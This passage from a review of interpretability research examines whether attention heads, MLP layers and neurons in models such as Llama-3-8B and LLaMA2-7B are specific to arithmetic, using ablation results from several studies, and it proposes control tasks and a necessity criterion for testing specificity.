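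| Indirect objects | Complete "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" | 100% |
| Copying colours | Choose the letter for an object's colour, which a short passage gives | 98–100% |
| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice science question | 82–94% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder one | 57–84% |

When the sets consisted of heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own set hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's set, with both zero and mean ablation. With mean ablation, the average difference was 1.6 percentage points for one selection method and 6.9 for the other.

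The make-up of the sets explains much of this. With the first selection method, the published sizes and percentages imply that addition's set contains all 28 MLP layers of both Llama models, 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B, and 23 or 24 of the 26 in the Gemma models. A model without this set has almost no MLPs and would probably be unable to answer science questions. A matched random set is also impossible here, because it should contain as many MLP layers as addition's set but come from outside it, and the Llama models have no other MLP layers.

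Smaller sets were more specific. Li and Subramani also tested sets limited to the top 1% of components. In most models, disrupting addition's set then harmed addition more than disrupting other tasks' sets did. In Llama-3.2-3B, addition's set has six components and on average shares only one with another task's set.

Addition, the only arithmetic task in the study, also stood out when they removed the shared and unshared parts of two sets separately. In the other five tasks, removing the shared part did the most damage, but for addition, removing the components found only for that task did more. This makes addition the clearest exception to the study's general conclusion.

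The sets separate much better when they consist of individual neurons. Removing addition's own neurons from Gemma 2 2B eliminated its accuracy on addition, while removing another task's neurons reduced that accuracy by 26% to 31% on average. Across the five models, the published counts imply that addition shares only 2% to 6% of its neurons with another task on average, whereas any two operations in Llama-3-8B share at least half of theirs.

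These figures come from different models and different ways of choosing neurons, so the comparison is rough. But Li and Subramani kept only neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's problems, and a general-purpose neuron should pass that filter easily. If such neurons made up most of the overlap between operations, they should also appear in the sets for science questions and logic.

Other units may work better than neurons for finding what all additions have in common. Li and Subramani also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses the model's state as a combination of a few learned features. In Gemma 2 2B, 41% of the features that mattered in a typical addition were recurring ones, compared with 4% of the neurons. Accuracy on addition again fell to zero when the recurring features were removed. So a component could be stable and fairly specific to addition without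 being a single neuron.

### A head that attends to digits, truth values and names

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the sets for all six tasks: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. L4H10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. L9H21 divided its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt.

The third head, L15H18, is more relevant to this question. It sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logic problems, and 47% to the names in the sentences about Bilbo and Frodo. Someone who studied this head only on arithmetic would probably have called it an operand head.

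L12H22 and L13H11 in LLaMA2-7B attend to the operands in all four operations, but that alone doesn't show they are specific to arithmetic. They might attend to whatever the current task requires, as L15H18 seems to. The evidence on L15H18 is preliminary because Li and Subramani looked at only 16 prompts per task, and because attention shows where a head copies from but not what it copies.

### What LLaMA2-7B loses without its arithmetic heads

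Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find the key heads for arithmetic, then tested LLaMA2-7B without them on the humanities questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 42.6%, whereas removing the same heads had reduced arithmetic accuracy by about 70%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so accuracy on the humanities questions could have fallen by about 18 points.

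This result is good evidence that the key heads aren't needed for everything, but weaker evidence that they are specific to arithmetic, because MMLU questions about law or philosophy rarely require fetching a number, and their answers are letters. The evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had also removed an equally large set of heads that does matter to MMLU. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the benchmark is just insensitive to losing a few of the model's 1,024 heads.

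They also repeated the search on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For the counterfactual prompts they kept the numbers and changed the request, for instance from calculating how many gigabytes are still available on a drive to describing their location. Six of the ten most important heads were the same as for plain arithmetic: L11H8, L12H22, L13H11, L15H26, L16H0 and L22H25. Removing different groups of heads had these effects:

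| Heads removed | Change in accuracy on plain arithmetic | Change in accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for plain arithmetic | −69% | Not reported |
| Top ten for GSM8K | Not reported | −65% |
| The six in both lists | −56% | −52% |
| The four found only for GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

The GSM8K figures must be shares of the original accuracy, because the intact model solves only 14.6% of the problems in the paper's other experiments. If it started at the same accuracy here, removing the four GSM8K heads lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The losses from removing each group separately add up to more than the loss from removing all ten heads, so the model must need both groups to solve some problems.

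The six shared heads mostly attend to operands and operators. In a problem about a drive that is 50% full, L13H11 attends to "50" and L11H8 to "%". The four heads outside this group mostly attend to ordinary text, such as "GB" or a full stop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that word problems combine text comprehension with arithmetic, and that the six shared heads handle the arithmetic.

It seems plausible that the shared heads are specific to arithmetic, but GSM8K can't confirm this because it also consists of arithmetic problems. Finding the same heads there shows that they also work in longer texts, not whether other kinds of task need them. The four GSM8K heads are more useful as a control. They matter to a difficult task in the same model, yet removing them barely affects plain arithmetic, so removing a few important heads doesn't always ruin arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues don't report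 the reverse test of removing the four heads found only for plain arithmetic and measuring performance on GSM8K.

Their fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Training only 32 key heads on mathematical problems raised accuracy on GSM8K from 14.6% to 27.4% and barely changed MMLU (46.0% before, 46.4% after). Training the whole model raised GSM8K to 24.6% but lowered MMLU to 40.5%. When they trained all the MLP layers along with the 32 heads, GSM8K reached 29.2% and MMLU fell to 43.9%.

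This would make sense if the heads were specialised and the MLP layers general. However, the 32 heads contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, and training so few parameters may do little harm wherever they are in the model. Training 32 randomly chosen heads in the same way would show how much the choice of heads matters.

### Retrieving a number without calculating

The heads and neurons in these studies could still be specific to numbers rather than to calculation. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-J on a task that separates the two. They told it how many Paul has of each of two items, then asked how many he has of one of them. The answer is a number, but the model only has to find it in the prompt. They also tested factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

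In arithmetic, the late MLPs at the final position accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all the MLPs, compared with 8.7% when the model retrieved a number and 4.2% when it recalled a fact. The number-retrieval task also has a numeric answer, so that alone doesn't explain the late MLPs' large role in arithmetic.

The late MLPs' share of the effect can fall even if their own effect stays the same, though, because a larger effect from the early MLPs also lowers it. In factual questions, most of the effect came from early MLPs at the subject of the question, and in number retrieval there was a strong effect at the name of the requested item. Comparing the size of the late MLPs' effect across tasks, rather than their share, would avoid this problem.

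Stolfo and colleagues then looked inside layer 19, which had the largest effect among the late layers on every task. They ranked 4,096 units by their effect and compared the top 400:

| Tasks compared | Share of the top 400 in common |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |
| Expected by chance | 9.8% |

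Arithmetic and factual recall share no more units than two random lists would. The overlap between arithmetic and number retrieval is about 13 points above chance, compared with 40 points for the two forms of arithmetic. Some of the overlap between arithmetic tasks therefore probably comes from having to produce a number, and the same could be true of the overlap between addition and division in Llama-3-8B.

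Stolfo and colleagues call these units neurons, but each one is a dimension of the MLP's output, which sums contributions from all the hidden neurons in the layer, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those for the hidden neurons of Llama-3-8B. They also treat arithmetic as a single task here and don't examine individual heads, so their result doesn't show whether the components common to all four operations are more or less specific to arithmetic than the rest.

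### Reading an expression without calculating it

Kisako and colleagues used an even closer control, giving the model the same kind of expression but a different task. Given "2 * 1 + 3", the model either calculates the answer or spells the expression out in words. In another task, it names the part to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". They compared these tasks with language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

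One study selected connections between components rather than components, and ran each task through the other tasks' circuits. Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in words gave similar circuits. Calculating expressions and spelling them out gave different circuits, even when the expressions were the same. Arithmetic circuits also had little in common with language circuits, including those for finding the grammatical structure of a short sentence.

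This finding and Li and Subramani's can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other because both studies treat each MLP layer as one unit. Two tasks can use the same layer but differ in which heads supply its input and which later components use its output. This difference shows up only when counting connections rather than layers.

The spelling task is a limited control because, in the main experiments, Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. To spell out "2 * 1 + 3", the model only had to produce "two", which didn't require the operators or the other numbers. A head that copies a later operand would therefore seem specific to calculation, even if the model also needed it to spell out the rest of the expression.

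Their arithmetic problems also mix operations, so none of their circuits is specific to addition, subtraction or multiplication alone. Naganna and colleagues separate the four operations but include no non-arithmetic task.

### A control for the shared components

A claim that a shared component is specific to arithmetic needs tests that start from components known to matter to all four operations, such as L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama-3-8B. Researchers could remove each of them during tasks that resemble arithmetic in some respects but not others:

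| Control task | Example | What the component probably does if removing it harms this task too |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a number from the problem | Answer "68" to "226 − 68 =" | Copies numbers for any purpose |
| Repeat the operator | Answer "−" to "226 − 68 =" | Copies the operator for any purpose |
| Repeat a word | Answer "dog" to "cat − dog =" | Copies whatever the task requires |
| Recall a number | Give the year in which a war ended | Helps to produce numbers |
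| Recall a fact without numbers | Name the country of a capital | Supports most tasks |

The control prompt could start with a few examples, such as "31 − 14 = 14", to get the model to repeat the second number. The last line would then be "226 − 68 =" in both the control and subtraction prompts, so only the task would differ.

The control tasks must not contain hidden arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B uses its addition neurons to work out which month is six months after August, so a calendar question would be a poor choice. The model must also score well above chance on each control task. Otherwise, removing a component could hardly lower its accuracy, even if the model uses that component for the task. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the Boolean problems, for example, is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

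Each removal also needs a comparison with the removal of random components of the same type, preferably from the same layers. With mean ablation, the averages should come from the task being tested. If they came from arithmetic prompts, the model would receive typical arithmetic activations while answering a question about capitals, and any harm might come from those activations rather than from the loss of the component.

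The necessity score described earlier, which subtracts the effect of removing a random set, could then provide a criterion. A shared set $S$ would count as specific to arithmetic if

$$\min_{o \in \{+,-,\times,\div\}} \text{necessity}_o(S) \; > \; \max_{t \in \text{controls}} \text{necessity}_t(S)$$

To count as specific to arithmetic, a set of components must have a higher necessity score for every operation than for any control. Suppose a set scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for the four operations, 0.1 for capitals and 0.6 for repeating a number. It would pass if capitals were the only control, but it fails once number repetition is included.

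The two operand heads would quite possibly fail in this way, because the model has to retrieve 68 whether it is repeating the number or subtracting it. The late neurons have a better chance. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 should be active for 226 − 68 but not when the model repeats 68. A harder test is to have the model repeat 158, the answer to 226 − 68. If the neuron is also active then, it helps the model output numbers in that range, whether or not the model has calculated them.
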